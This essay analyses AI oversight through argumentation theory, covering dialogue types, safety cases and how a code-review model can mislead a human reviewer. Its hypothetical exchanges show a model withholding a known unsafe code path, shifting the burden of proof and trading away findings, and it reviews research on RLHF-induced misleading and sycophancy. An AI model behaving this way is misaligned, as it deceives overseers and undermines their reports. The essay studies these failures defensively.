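Walton reproduces a complete deliberation dialogue between a doctor and a patient with hepatitis. The patient refuses treatment because he feels well and has always avoided medicines. The doctor warns that the virus can cause no symptoms for 30 years, says that treatment has an 80% chance of success, and promises that they can stop if the side effects are too severe. The patient agrees. But the doctor recommends the treatment from the start, so under Hitchcock and colleagues' definition the dialogue looks more like persuasion about an action.

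The patient also has to take the 80% on trust. Lamiani and colleagues' coding records whether doctor and patient discussed the problem and reached a commitment, but not whether the facts they relied on were correct. A software team could classify its merge decisions in the same way and might learn how often reviewers approve changes without discussion, but even a complete deliberation wouldn't show that the code was safe.

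### Standards for acting and standards for believing

A deliberation only has to find the best available option, so the reviewer may be right to merge a change on weak evidence if the code it replaces is probably worse. It would still be a mistake to record the feature as safe, because the reviewer has only established that it is probably better than the old code. Another team might see that record a few months later and use the feature for medical files.

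The two standards also allow different kinds of reasons. Hitchcock and colleagues point out that goals and preferences are legitimate grounds for choosing an action but not for deciding what is true. For example, a team can count a promise to a customer as a good reason to merge by Friday, but not as evidence that the code is safe.

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, explain the difference in terms of choice. We can choose our goals and actions, but complete information would leave us only one rational choice of beliefs. They write an argument for an action in this form:

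In circumstances R, we should do A, to bring about S, which will realise goal G and promote value V.

For the merge, the circumstances R include the claim that the server leaves file names unchanged, the action A is merging, and the result S is a download feature that works on Friday. The goal G is to give a customer her documents, and the value V is her trust in the company. The sixteen critical questions help to separate the facts from the choices. Whether R is true and whether A would bring about S are factual questions, but asking whether another action would serve G or V equally well leaves room for choice. For example, the team could email the documents to the customer and postpone the merge.

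#### Prakken's rule for combining them

Prakken's *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* formalises the difference by proposing sceptical reasoning about facts and credulous reasoning about actions. When two arguments conflict and neither wins, sceptical reasoning accepts neither, while credulous reasoning allows a choice between them.

His example is John, a lecturer who wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk in a distant town that day. He can't work in a car or on a bus, so he must choose between the paper and the talk. His friend Bob then tells him about a train, which would let him do both. Another friend, Mary, warns of a rail strike, but Bob doesn't believe there will be one. John has no reason to trust one friend more than the other.

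Prakken's method has three steps:

1. Find the settled arguments. Start with those that no other argument defeats, add any that these defend by defeating their attackers, and repeat until there is nothing to add. The arguments for and against a strike defeat each other, so neither is settled.
2. Discard every argument that a factual argument defeats, unless a settled argument defeats that factual argument in turn. This removes the plan to take the train, because nothing settled answers Mary's warning.
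3. Group the remaining arguments into the largest possible sets that contain no conflicts and can defend themselves against attack. John may choose any of these sets. One lets him finish the paper, and others let him travel by car or bus and give the talk.

In Prakken's system, an argument about what to do can never defeat an argument about the facts. For example, John's desire to take the train, however strong, is not evidence that it will run.

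The same method would help the reviewer. Suppose the model's answer is that the server leaves file names unchanged, another model gives the opposite answer, and nobody has tested the claim. A release to all customers depends on this unsettled claim, so the reviewer should discard that option. She may still choose between waiting and a staff-only release, because neither relies on the server being safe.

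This still leaves room to act on uncertain facts, as people often must. John could reasonably go to the station if he kept his car nearby in case there was no train. For that plan, he only has to accept that there might be a strike, which he can do without deciding which friend is right. The reviewer can likewise take a calculated risk, provided she records it as a risk and not as a finding that the feature is safe. If she needs that finding, she has to settle the factual question separately, and *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* suggests an inquiry for this.

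### Factual claims in a decision to deploy

A company deciding whether to deploy an AI system faces a larger version of the merge decision. It may prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to deploy in a particular way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also published it as a post.

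In their scenario, an AI company uses a system internally for AI research. One copy, the oracle, answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another copy works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The safety case rests on four main claims:

1. Training through debate has brought the system close to an equilibrium, in which both debaters nearly always play their best strategies.
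2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising above ε.
4. With this error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The company needs evidence for the claim about equilibrium, just as the reviewer needs evidence about the server, because deciding to deploy doesn't make the claim true. But the company can make the last claim easier to defend by changing the deployment, for example by keeping the datacentre offline.

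An example with invented numbers shows why the last claim is necessary. Suppose the system takes N = 1,000 actions in each run, has an error rate of ε = 0.1%, and would need at least Z = 20 bad actions in one run to sabotage the research. It makes εN = 1 mistake per run on average. If mistakes were independent, 20 in one run would be almost impossible. But UK AISI makes the worst-case assumption that the system may be choosing its mistakes as a competent schemer would. It could make none in 19 runs and 20 in the next without changing the average. The average error rate alone therefore guarantees only that the chance of sabotage in a run is at most εN/Z, or 5%. The company would need further evidence that the system can't concentrate its mistakes in one run.

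UK AISI acknowledges that nobody can make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques. In particular, nobody can reliably show that a model didn't avoid certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. A company could decide that deployment was its best option anyway, but it would still lack the evidence for a strong safety case.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more generally because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A safety case can still change the company's options if work on it starts early enough, but once the company has decided to deploy, it can only be an attempt at persuasion. Buhl and colleagues' sketch partly follows the industry approach, because its plan includes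 the offline datacentre and the regular resets from the beginning.

### Whether the model may propose options

Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, but let the oracle help researchers brainstorm and prioritise research directions. It probably can't do this without some judgement of which results are worth having. A more cautious reviewer might let the model supply facts but not suggest what to do. UK AISI lists persuasion, misleading advice and overreliance among the oracle's risks, and says that the oracle needs its own safety argument.

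There is a good case for letting the model make proposals. Hitchcock and colleagues observe that the best option for a group may be one that no single participant could have justified, because each has only some of the information. For example, the reviewer may know that only ten customers need the feature this month, and the model may have read code that can restrict a feature to a list of accounts. Together they can work out a plan to release the feature to just those ten customers. Limiting the model to facts wouldn't remove its influence, since its selection of facts could still steer her.

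Letting the model confirm the decision is riskier. Hitchcock and colleagues treat participants as equals and assume that each must confirm an option, so a model with full rights could veto the rejection of its own code. They note, however, that a group could adopt another voting procedure. They contrast their framework with TRAINS, a 1990s computer assistant for a rail-freight scheduler, which put the user's goals first. That inequality suits oversight because the reviewer should have the final say.

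It also affects who bears the burden of proof. Atkinson and colleagues discuss online debates on questions such as whether colleges should ban fraternities. The debaters have no power to impose a ban, so they are engaged in persuasion about an action, even though the debates look like deliberations. The same is true of a model that recommends merging its own change but can't merge it. The model has to satisfy the reviewer's criteria. If she agreed to work out shared criteria with it instead, as Jane and George did with Harry, she would lose the right to insist on her own.

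A mediator could help keep proposals under control. *Deliberation dialogues for reasoning about safety critical actions* describes proCLAIM, a system in which a mediator program guides participants through the permitted moves, rejects irrelevant arguments and assesses the rest. In the code review, a mediator could reject "customers are waiting" as an argument that the feature is safe but accept it as an argument for merging soon. But screening arguments can't reveal an option that nobody has proposed, so it would help if the reviewer wrote down her own options before reading the model's.

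## How one type of dialogue turns into another

If the reviewer lets "customers are waiting" influence her while she is still checking whether the change is safe, the conversation has moved from a question of fact to a question of what to do. Such a move from one dialogue type to another is called a dialectical shift. Many shifts are useful, but Aberdein points out that they can cause trouble when a participant doesn't notice them, because people may then use tactics that no longer suit the conversation.

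### Licit and illicit shifts

Walton repeats a standard example in which two agents deliberate about how to hang a picture and conclude that they need a hammer and a nail. One knows where to find a hammer and the other has an idea where to get a nail, so they negotiate over who will fetch which. The negotiation helps them carry out their plan, and even if it fails, they learn that they need a different one, such as phoning a handyman. This is an embedding, a licit shift in which the second dialogue serves the goal of the first and the agents then return to the first.

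Walton contrasts this with a negotiation between a union and management that deteriorates into a quarrel. Bitter personal attacks don't bring a settlement closer and may prevent one, for instance by leading to a strike. This shift is illicit because it obstructs the goal of the dialogue it interrupts.

Žagar (2018), in *Between fallacies and more fallacies?*, sets out the questions to ask when it is unclear whether a shift in dialogue is legitimate. What type of dialogue was this supposed to be, and what type has it become? Judged by the goals and standards of the original dialogue, does the new one support those goals, at least leave room for them, or block them? Did the participants agree to the change? A conversation that began as an inquiry can therefore become an excellent negotiation and still involve an illicit shift.

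Walton and Macagno give an example in which a shift rescues a negotiation. A homeowner and a contractor disagree about how deep a house's foundations should be. The contractor suggests two feet and argues that the owner should give way this time, because the contractor gave way over the roof. The owner instead asks what the official standards are and how deep the neighbours' foundations go. A concession about the roof could not have supplied this information, and once they have it, the two can return to the contract.

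A shift can be licit without being an embedding. Walton and Macagno also describe negotiators who finish their business, meet in a bar and start arguing about soccer. The new dialogue is unrelated to the old one, but it does no harm because both parties have accepted a new goal.

### Fallacies as concealed shifts

Walton (1992), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, explains several familiar fallacies as shifts from one type of dialogue to another. On this account, an argument that is reasonable in one type can be fallacious in another. For example, a union may threaten to strike during a negotiation, but the threat is not evidence for any claim about the company's finances.

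*Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory* (Macagno, 2008) discusses a medical case in which the type of dialogue changed. A woman with peritonitis refused an operation that she would probably die without. Her family told the surgeon that they would blame him for her death if he didn't operate. The threat turned a discussion about the right treatment decision into a negotiation over the surgeon's own interests, although he had not agreed to negotiate.

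In the *fallacy of bargaining*, a participant makes an offer when they should give an argument. *Knowing when to bargain* (Wells and Reed, 2006) retells Walton and Krabbe's example of a finance minister who has profited from certain tax exemptions. He argues that the exemptions should be allowed for the time being, without penalties. He then tells his critics that if they don't press for penalties, he won't oppose a bill that benefits them. The offer may appeal to his critics, but he has stopped defending his position.

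Walton and Macagno reserve the word "fallacious" for shifts that a participant uses to get their own way. If a negotiation turns into a quarrel that neither side wanted, the shift is merely unhelpful. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, whose purposes are uncertain. Both kinds of shift can mislead a judge equally, so asking whether the shift obstructs the original goal is more practical for oversight.

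This way of explaining fallacies has drawn objections. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007), in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, argue that the notion of a dialogue type mixes a kind of speech event that people actually engage in with a normative model of how argument should go. A change from one kind of event to another is not a fault in itself. Many faults also involve no shift. Inventing a quotation, for example, is a fault whether a model does it in an inquiry, a debate or a negotiation. Dufour, in *What Makes a Fallacy Serious?*, adds that Walton counts only serious flaws as fallacies but doesn't explain what makes a flaw serious.

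These objections limit what the idea of a shift can explain, but a judge can still use it to find errors that she could miss by checking statements one at a time. Even if every statement in a conversation is true, she may draw the wrong conclusion because she mistakes an advocate's selection of facts for a complete report.

### Combining dialogues formally

*A formal framework for inter-agent dialogues* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) shows how software agents could move openly between dialogues. The framework has three levels. The lowest contains the topics under discussion, the middle contains the dialogues about them, and the top is a control layer where the agents decide which dialogues to enter. The table shows four ways to combine two dialogues, G and H.

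| Combination | What happens | In the code review |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration, Gⁿ | G runs n times, each time to its end | The models repeat their inquiry after each revision of the code |
| Sequence, G; H | G ends, then H begins | An inquiry into safety ends, then the team deliberates about merging |
| Parallel, G ∩ H | G and H run at the same time until both end | One pair of models examines file names while another examines access rights |
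| Embedding, G[H\|Φ] | G runs through the moves Φ, H runs to its end, then G resumes | The reviewer interrupts the inquiry to ask which function opens files |

The agents can also test whether a proposition p is true. If it is false, the innermost open dialogue ends at once. For example, if a model is arguing that the cleaning function catches every dangerous name and a test shows that "....//" gets through, the dialogue ends because the claim is false.

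A dialogue begins only when an agent proposes it in the control layer and all the participants agree. During any dialogue, a participant may propose a return to the control layer, and the participants can agree to stop before reaching their goal.

McBurney and Parsons illustrate this with the sale of a used car. The buyer asks which models are available. The seller first proposes an embedded dialogue about the budget, learns that it is $8,000, and then lists three cars. Later they argue over which criteria the buyer should use and can't agree, so the buyer proposes a negotiation. He offers to accept the number of previous owners as his third criterion if the seller accepts mileage instead of engine condition as the second, and the seller agrees.

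McBurney and Parsons acknowledge, citing Walton and Krabbe, that not everyone accepts a negotiation inside a persuasion dialogue. They think the participants should decide which combinations of dialogue types are desirable. This is reasonable for the buyer's criteria, which he is free to bargain over, but bargaining can't determine whether mileage is a reliable guide to the state of an engine.

Consent is also too weak a safeguard if the judge's consent isn't required. Two models might agree to bargain over their findings while the judge is waiting for a report. The judge should therefore have to approve every change of dialogue type. Even then, McBurney and Parsons's framework relies on agents behaving reasonably, which a judge can't take for granted.

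### From information-seeking to persuasion

Suppose the reviewer asks the model which code opens a customer's file. It replies, "The download function does, after the cleaning function has removed every '../' from the file name. This is a standard approach and all the tests pass, so the change is ready to merge." She asks whether anything else opens files. "Nothing that the download function relies on." The new feature also links to an older preview page that opens files without cleaning their names, but the model doesn't mention it.

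The reviewer asked for information and received a case for merging, but she still assumes that the model's answer would have included anything important. In an information-seeking dialogue, the lack of a warning is at least weak evidence that there is nothing to warn about, but in persuasion it is hardly evidence at all because participants, as Walton notes, present only the information that helps their side. Macagno describes the same fault in news reports that present persuasion as information by supporting one party to a controversy without giving the other's view.

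A shift to persuasion would be legitimate if the reviewer doubted the first reply and challenged the model to defend it. She would then know she was hearing one side, and the defence might give her something to check.

### From inquiry to persuasion

Suppose two models are trying to find out together whether any file name can get past the cleaning function. The first concludes early that none can. The second suggests trying "....//". The first replies, "Customers don't type names like that. Can you show that anyone has ever used one to reach another customer's files?" and then gives three more reasons why the function is sound.

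In an inquiry, the first model should have tried the name, but it defends its earlier answer and leaves the other model to prove it wrong. The inquiry was supposed to prove that no dangerous name gets through, but the feature now counts as safe unless someone proves that one does.

If the second model gives up, the reviewer may read "we found no way past the cleaning function". She still wrongly assumes that both models looked for one, and that the first searched for flaws in its own answer as hard as for support. Mansuri and colleagues' reasoning models similarly withheld clues against their own answers.

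Defending an earlier answer can be legitimate. Walton and Macagno observe that someone who reaches a conclusion during an inquiry will then want to convince the others. A mathematician does this when she presents a proof to her collaborators, and their attempts to find a gap in it help the inquiry. The shift from inquiry to persuasion becomes illicit when the speaker would go on defending the conclusion even after others had found a gap in it.

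### From inquiry to bargaining

Two models that disagree may also reach a shared answer by trading. Suppose one objects that the download feature records customers' file names in a log and that the cleaning function may miss "....//". The other replies, "I'll accept the logging problem if you drop the point about the dots." The first model agrees. Their joint report reads, "We found one minor flaw, in the logging. The feature is otherwise safe."

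Nobody answered the objection about "....//", but the reviewer assumes that the models examined every objection and that those missing from the report failed. The same thing can happen with numbers. If one model puts the chance of a flaw at 10% and the other at 90%, they might settle on 50%, a figure that neither believes. Models can also fall into an agreement trap without a trade, when one gives way to the other. But a developer who rewards both models for producing a joint answer gives them a reason to trade.

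Bargaining can be a sensible response to some disagreements. *Splitting a Difference of Opinion* (Van Laar and Krabbe, 2018) considers people who can't agree on the merits of a proposed policy or action. They may prefer a compromise that is nobody's first choice to a lasting conflict. They may also have more principled motives, such as the wish to be democratic or to foster a sense of community. The compromise settles their difference of opinion without resolving it, because neither side has changed its mind about which proposal is better.

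Wells and Reed turn the idea into rules for software agents. One agent makes a request and tries to persuade another to grant it. The agents may switch to negotiation only if the first still stands by its request and the second has just rejected it. Wells and Reed concede that this doesn't fully exclude the fallacy of bargaining, since the first agent might never have argued for its request. They suggest a stricter rule that requires it to have defended the request at least once.

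Even the stricter rule wouldn't help the reviewer, because two models can defend their views at length and still trade them afterward. The rules were also designed for requests, where an acceptable compromise may be all the agents need. A compromise about whether "....//" gets through has no such value. The models may bargain over which of them will test the name, like the two agents with the hammer and nail, but the answer has to come from the test.

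### From inquiry to deliberation

The last shift is from "is it safe?" to "is it worth it?". Suppose the reviewer asks the model to find out how the other company's server rewrites file names. "Very few customers would know how to exploit that," it replies. "We can switch the feature off within minutes, and a delay would break our promise to a large customer. I'd go ahead." She is convinced and marks the security review complete.

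Everything the model mentioned is relevant to whether the team should merge, but none of it shows what the server does. The reviewer has only received a recommendation, but she goes on assuming that her question was answered to the high standard of an inquiry.

A deliberation can legitimately embed a factual question. In Walton and Macagno's example, people deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor consult experts on whether reactors are safe, and the answer informs their decision. The reviewer could also have closed her inquiry by finding the evidence insufficient, and only then opened a deliberation, which McBurney and Parsons call a sequence.

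### Does training produce these shifts?

Most of the evidence is about shifts into persuasion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers and usually train a second model to predict those judgments. They then reward the first model for answers that the second rates highly. As with consultancy, this can reward the model for persuading people even if the developers want it to inform them.

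In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained small models on questions about long stories and on programming problems. For the story questions, they used one reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers and another based on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded a solution if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

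People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved their answers more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | Share of people's judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
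|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

On the story questions, the trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs, so they had not become careless. A cleaning function that handles "../" but misses "....//" would also get past a reviewer who tests only the obvious "../".

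More recent work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original experiment's code cut the stories off so early that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right, even though it can't learn which answers are right.

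Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it was about 50% after training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

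The table is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence about training in which neither the model nor the source of its reward can tell what is true. Some oversight may come close to this, such as when a reviewer who can't find out how the other company's server behaves rewards a model for convincing her.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they state that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a model without an opponent learned to exploit its judge. This result also supports the concern, though the judge was another model.

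#### Sycophancy

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which is called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier evidence of it in medicine, politics and theorem proving, and in conversations where users press the model over several turns. Some forms grow stronger after RLHF, possibly because people prefer answers that affirm their position. Shapira and colleagues note that evaluations of sycophancy show where it occurs but don't identify its cause, and they try to explain how training on preferences amplifies it.

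Even a slight preference for agreement in the reward can have a large effect, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose agreeing with a user's mistake earns an extra reward of δ, and β measures how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. In the idealised solution, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, a model that agreed with 20% of mistakes before training agrees with about 40% afterwards, because its odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to about 0.68.

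Sycophancy doesn't fit neatly into any of the four oversight shifts, because the model has no thesis of its own to defend. Suppose the reviewer writes, "The cleaning function looks fine to me. Do you agree?" and the model agrees. She has asked for information and takes the reply as a second opinion, but the model may only be repeating what she already believes.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a remedy based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method from economics meant to give honest answers the highest scores. Changing the reward directly is promising because instructions alone did not keep Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' critic honest. However, an honest model can still miss a flaw.

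## Detecting an illicit shift

A reviewer usually can't change how a model was trained, but she can read the transcript. The model's wording may show that the dialogue she asked for has turned into a different type that obstructs the original purpose. However, the same wording can be a warning sign in one type of dialogue and normal in another.

### What a detector can observe

The detector could be the reviewer, another model that reads the transcript, or a program that checks each move against a protocol. All three could look for the six signs below.

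| Sign | Persuasion | Inquiry | Information-seeking | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A move that doesn't belong | An offer or a threat | An offer to trade one finding for another | A recommendation nobody asked for | Confirming an option nobody has recommended |
| The burden of proof changes hands | The doubter has to disprove the claim | One participant's answer stands unless another refutes it | The person asking has to show that the answer is wrong | An option stands unless someone proves it harmful |
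| The topic changes | From the disputed claim to one that is easier to defend | From what is true to what is worth doing | From the question to the case for an answer | From what to do to who was right earlier |
| A commitment disappears without a retraction | Suspicious | Suspicious, along with everything that rests on it | Suspicious if a new answer replaces the old one without comment | Normal for proposals, suspicious for assertions |
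| One-sided evidence | Normal | Strong sign of persuasion | Strong sign of persuasion | Suspicious if it always favours the same option |
| No attempt to attack one's own claim | Normal | Strong sign of persuasion | Suspicious if the model ignores a request for weaknesses | Suspicious if objections never change the proposal |

One-sided evidence is one of the clearest signs that a model in an inquiry has started to defend an answer, but it is uninformative in a debate, where the reviewer expects it from both models. Someone therefore has to declare the intended type of dialogue before anyone can interpret a detector's results.

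The dialogue types must also be distinct enough for a detector to check the rules of each. *DICE-BENCH* (2025), a test of how well language models use software tools in group conversations, treats inquiry and information-seeking as one type. Its indicators are frequent questions and answers about facts and sources, no offers or trade-offs, and an ending when the facts are clear, not when the participants agree. These would help expose two models that bargain over their findings. But a model in an inquiry must also look for ways its own answer could be wrong, and a detector that merged the two types couldn't check whether it did.

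Participants in a conversation can become committed to a proposition that nobody has asserted. Macagno discusses the question "Have you stopped abusing your spouse?", where both "yes" and "no" accept that the abuse took place. Walton calls a proposition taken for granted in this way a *dark-side commitment*. His remedy is to check whether earlier moves in the dialogue have established what a question presupposes, since the question is in order only if they have. Suppose a model outputs, "Now that we've dealt with file names, shall we talk about Friday's release?" This presupposes that the discussion of file names is finished, and a detector should check whether anybody established that.

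### A procedure for the reviewer

The following procedure is a proposal that combines ideas from the literature. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Declare the type.** Before the conversation starts, the reviewer writes down the question, the type of dialogue, who bears the burden of proof and what would count as an answer.
2. **Label each move.** The detector classifies every statement as a claim, a challenge, grounds for a claim, a concession, a retraction, a question or a proposal.
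3. **Update the commitment stores.** The detector records what each move adds or removes, along with anything the participants have taken for granted.
4. **Flag the signs.** The detector marks moves outside the protocol and any other sign from the table.
5. **Ask whether the new dialogue serves the old goal.** If a flag marks a change of type, the reviewer decides whether the change helps to answer her original question and whether she agreed to it.
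6. **Return or stop.** She allows a useful detour to finish and then returns to the question. If the change obstructs her goal, she returns at once. If the model won't return, she stops and records the question as open.

Software can already do part of this. Robinson and colleagues built a table of permitted replies into their platform for persuasion dialogues. For example, a participant asked "why p?" may give grounds for p, assert those grounds as a claim or retract p. "Can you show that p is false?" is not in the table, so a program could flag it as an attempt to move the burden of proof. The platform also uses a language model to recognise when two differently worded commitments mean the same thing, which a detector would need to do to find contradictions.

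The labels have to allow for untidy speech. In one example from the coding scheme in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025), a student says "Yeah" and then "Or no", and each utterance gets its own label. With one of the paper's labelling prompts, the model gets a snapshot of the conversation and labels only the last utterance. A detector would have to work the same way during a live review.

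*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a comparable record for AI agents. The system would classify each claim before testing it, record the standard of evidence and the verdict, and correct mistakes by adding entries instead of deleting old ones. An agent couldn't commit to a plan without such a record. In the paper's illustration, a model confidently predicts that a flood-rescue plan will succeed, although its own scores show little support for the prediction. The system postpones the decision, sends a drone to look, and then approves a different route. The paper reports no experiments, but the rule against deleting entries would suit a detector, which has to catch claims that are dropped without acknowledgment.

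### An annotated exchange

Suppose the reviewer and the model begin an inquiry into whether any file name lets a customer reach a file outside the documents folder. The cleaning function is the original one, which deletes "../" in a single pass. Both are supposed to look for such a name.

| Move | What happens | Label | Change in commitments | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer asks which code opens customers' files. | Question | None | Shift to information-seeking |
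| 2 | The model answers that only the download function does. | Claim | Model: only the download function opens files | None |
| 3 | The model claims that no name gets out of the folder, since the cleaning function deletes "../" wherever it occurs. | Claim with grounds | Model: no name gets out; the function deletes "../" wherever it occurs | None |
| 4 | The reviewer asks why one pass is enough. | Challenge | None | None |
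| 5 | The model asks her to name a customer who has ever got out. | Counter-challenge | None | Not a permitted reply; the burden of proof moves to the reviewer |
| 6 | The reviewer asks the model to look for a name that survives the cleaning. | Request | None | None |
| 7 | The model replies that all the tests pass and that the preview page has opened files safely for years. | Grounds | Model: the tests pass; the preview page opens files safely | One-sided evidence; no attack on its own claim; conflict with move 2 |
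| 8 | The model suggests that, with file names settled, they discuss Friday's release. | Proposal | Both, unless the reviewer objects: file names are settled | New topic; nobody has established the presupposition |
| 9 | The reviewer denies that file names are settled and repeats her request. | Denial and request | Reviewer: no longer committed to "file names are settled"; model: must defend it | Return to the inquiry |
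| 10 | The model tries some short names, reports that "....//" becomes "../", and retracts its claim that no name gets out. | Claim and retraction | Model: "....//" becomes "../"; "no name gets out" removed | None |

The flag on move 1 is harmless. The reviewer changed the type of dialogue herself, and she learned from the answer which code to examine, so the shift was an embedding. Moves 5 and 7 are different because the model defends its claim instead of looking for a dangerous name. A defence that answered her challenge, such as a proof that one pass is enough, would have helped the inquiry.

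Move 8 would be reasonable after the inquiry, but here it would end the search early. When the reviewer denies the commitment in move 9, she follows a rule of Walton's. On Macagno's reading, a participant who denies a dark-side commitment forces the other party to support that commitment openly. If the model had ignored her request again, she should have stopped and recorded the question as open. She could then have tested names herself, or announced a debate and brought in a second model to argue against the first.

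The most valuable flag is the conflict between moves 2 and 7. Each statement sounds harmless alone, but if only the download function opens files, the preview page can't open them too. The reviewer never asked about that page, which opens files without cleaning their names. If she had stopped after finding the "....//" attack, she would have fixed only that hole.

### How reliably people label dialogues

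The procedure is useful only if different readers label the moves in roughly the same way. There appears to be no tested detector of illicit shifts, so the evidence comes from research on related tasks. *Walton's types of argumentation dialogues as classroom discourse sequences* (Rapanta and Christodoulou) labelled types of dialogue in school lessons. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2025) collected judgments of arguments in debates. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) labelled persuasive techniques in everyday conversations.

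All three report a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Research | What they labelled | Who agreed with whom | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapanta and Christodoulou | Types of dialogue sequence | Two researchers | 0.80 |
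| De Wynter and Yuan | Quality of arguments | Five professional annotators | 0.86 |
| De Wynter and Yuan | Winner of the debate | Five professional annotators | 0.41 |
| De Wynter and Yuan | Both of these | Language models and people | 0 to 0.6, averaging at most 0.3 |
| Poungpeth and colleagues | Persuasive techniques | Two expert annotators | 0.60 averaged over techniques, 0.85 over all labels pooled |

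The most relevant result comes from classrooms. Rapanta and Christodoulou divided 20 secondary-school lessons into 570 sequences and looked for information-seeking, inquiry, discovery and persuasion. After coding lessons together and working out a decision tree, they each coded a fifth of the lessons alone and agreed on 83.4% of the labels.

This is encouraging, but the two people who agreed had also designed the scheme, which favoured agreement. Persuasion was also rare. Information-seeking made up 29% of the sequences and inquiry 14%, leaving only about 5% for discovery and persuasion together. If the double-coded lessons were typical, they contained about six sequences of those two types. The high kappa is therefore little evidence that people can recognise persuasion. The scheme also had no label for deliberation, so it couldn't have recorded a shift from "is it safe?" to "is it worth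 it?".

Another approach is to ask people how they argue. *Dialogue types* (Cionea, Hample and Fink, 2013) developed questionnaire scales for persuasion, negotiation, information-seeking and eristic dialogue. *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) added scales for inquiry, deliberation and giving information. People rated statements such as "I try to find the truth" (inquiry) and "I try to weigh the options with the other person" (deliberation) from 0 to 100.

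The new scales were reliable in the sense that people answered the statements within each scale consistently. But people who scored high on information-seeking also tended to score high on negotiation, deliberation and inquiry. Researchers had earlier found high correlations between persuasion, negotiation and information-seeking, and questioned whether people can tell these apart in everyday arguments. The scales measure how people think they usually argue, not whether two readers would give the same label to a transcript. A model's description of its own intentions would be even weaker evidence.

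### Language models that argue and label

De Wynter and Yuan tested whether language models can follow formal rules of debate and judge the result. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules of DE, a formal dialogue model for educational debate with five kinds of move: assertions, questions, challenges, withdrawals and demands to resolve an issue. Under the original rules, the model sometimes questioned everything a person said, point by point. De Wynter and Yuan limited the number of questions and added rules for conceding.

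The revised version worked well as a debater. People rated their debates with it 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.2 for ordinary ChatGPT, although there were only 28 and 10 debates, respectively. Four other models then judged these debates and 13 more between models. They often fixed on a single label. On average, they named a winner who didn't have the highest total score for arguments 41% of the time, compared with 27% for people.

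De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models don't understand the dialogues. That goes further than their evidence, since the professional annotators also agreed poorly about who had won, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The results do show that a model's skill in debate doesn't guarantee that it can judge one. The study didn't test how well models recognise types of dialogue, because they labelled only the quality of arguments and the winner.

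Robinson and colleagues come closer to the second step of the procedure. They compared several models on hand-labelled moves and used the best, GPT-4o, in the debates with human participants. Classifying moves is a more promising basis for a detector than asking readers for their general impression. When seven crowdworkers compared how persuasive two excerpts were, their agreement was only 0.188 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

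The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues is the closest thing to a test for unannounced persuasion. They took questions from 40 Reddit posts on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations, then simulated conversations between users and five language models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from models that had no instructions to persuade, compared with 63.4% of 372 human replies to the same posts.

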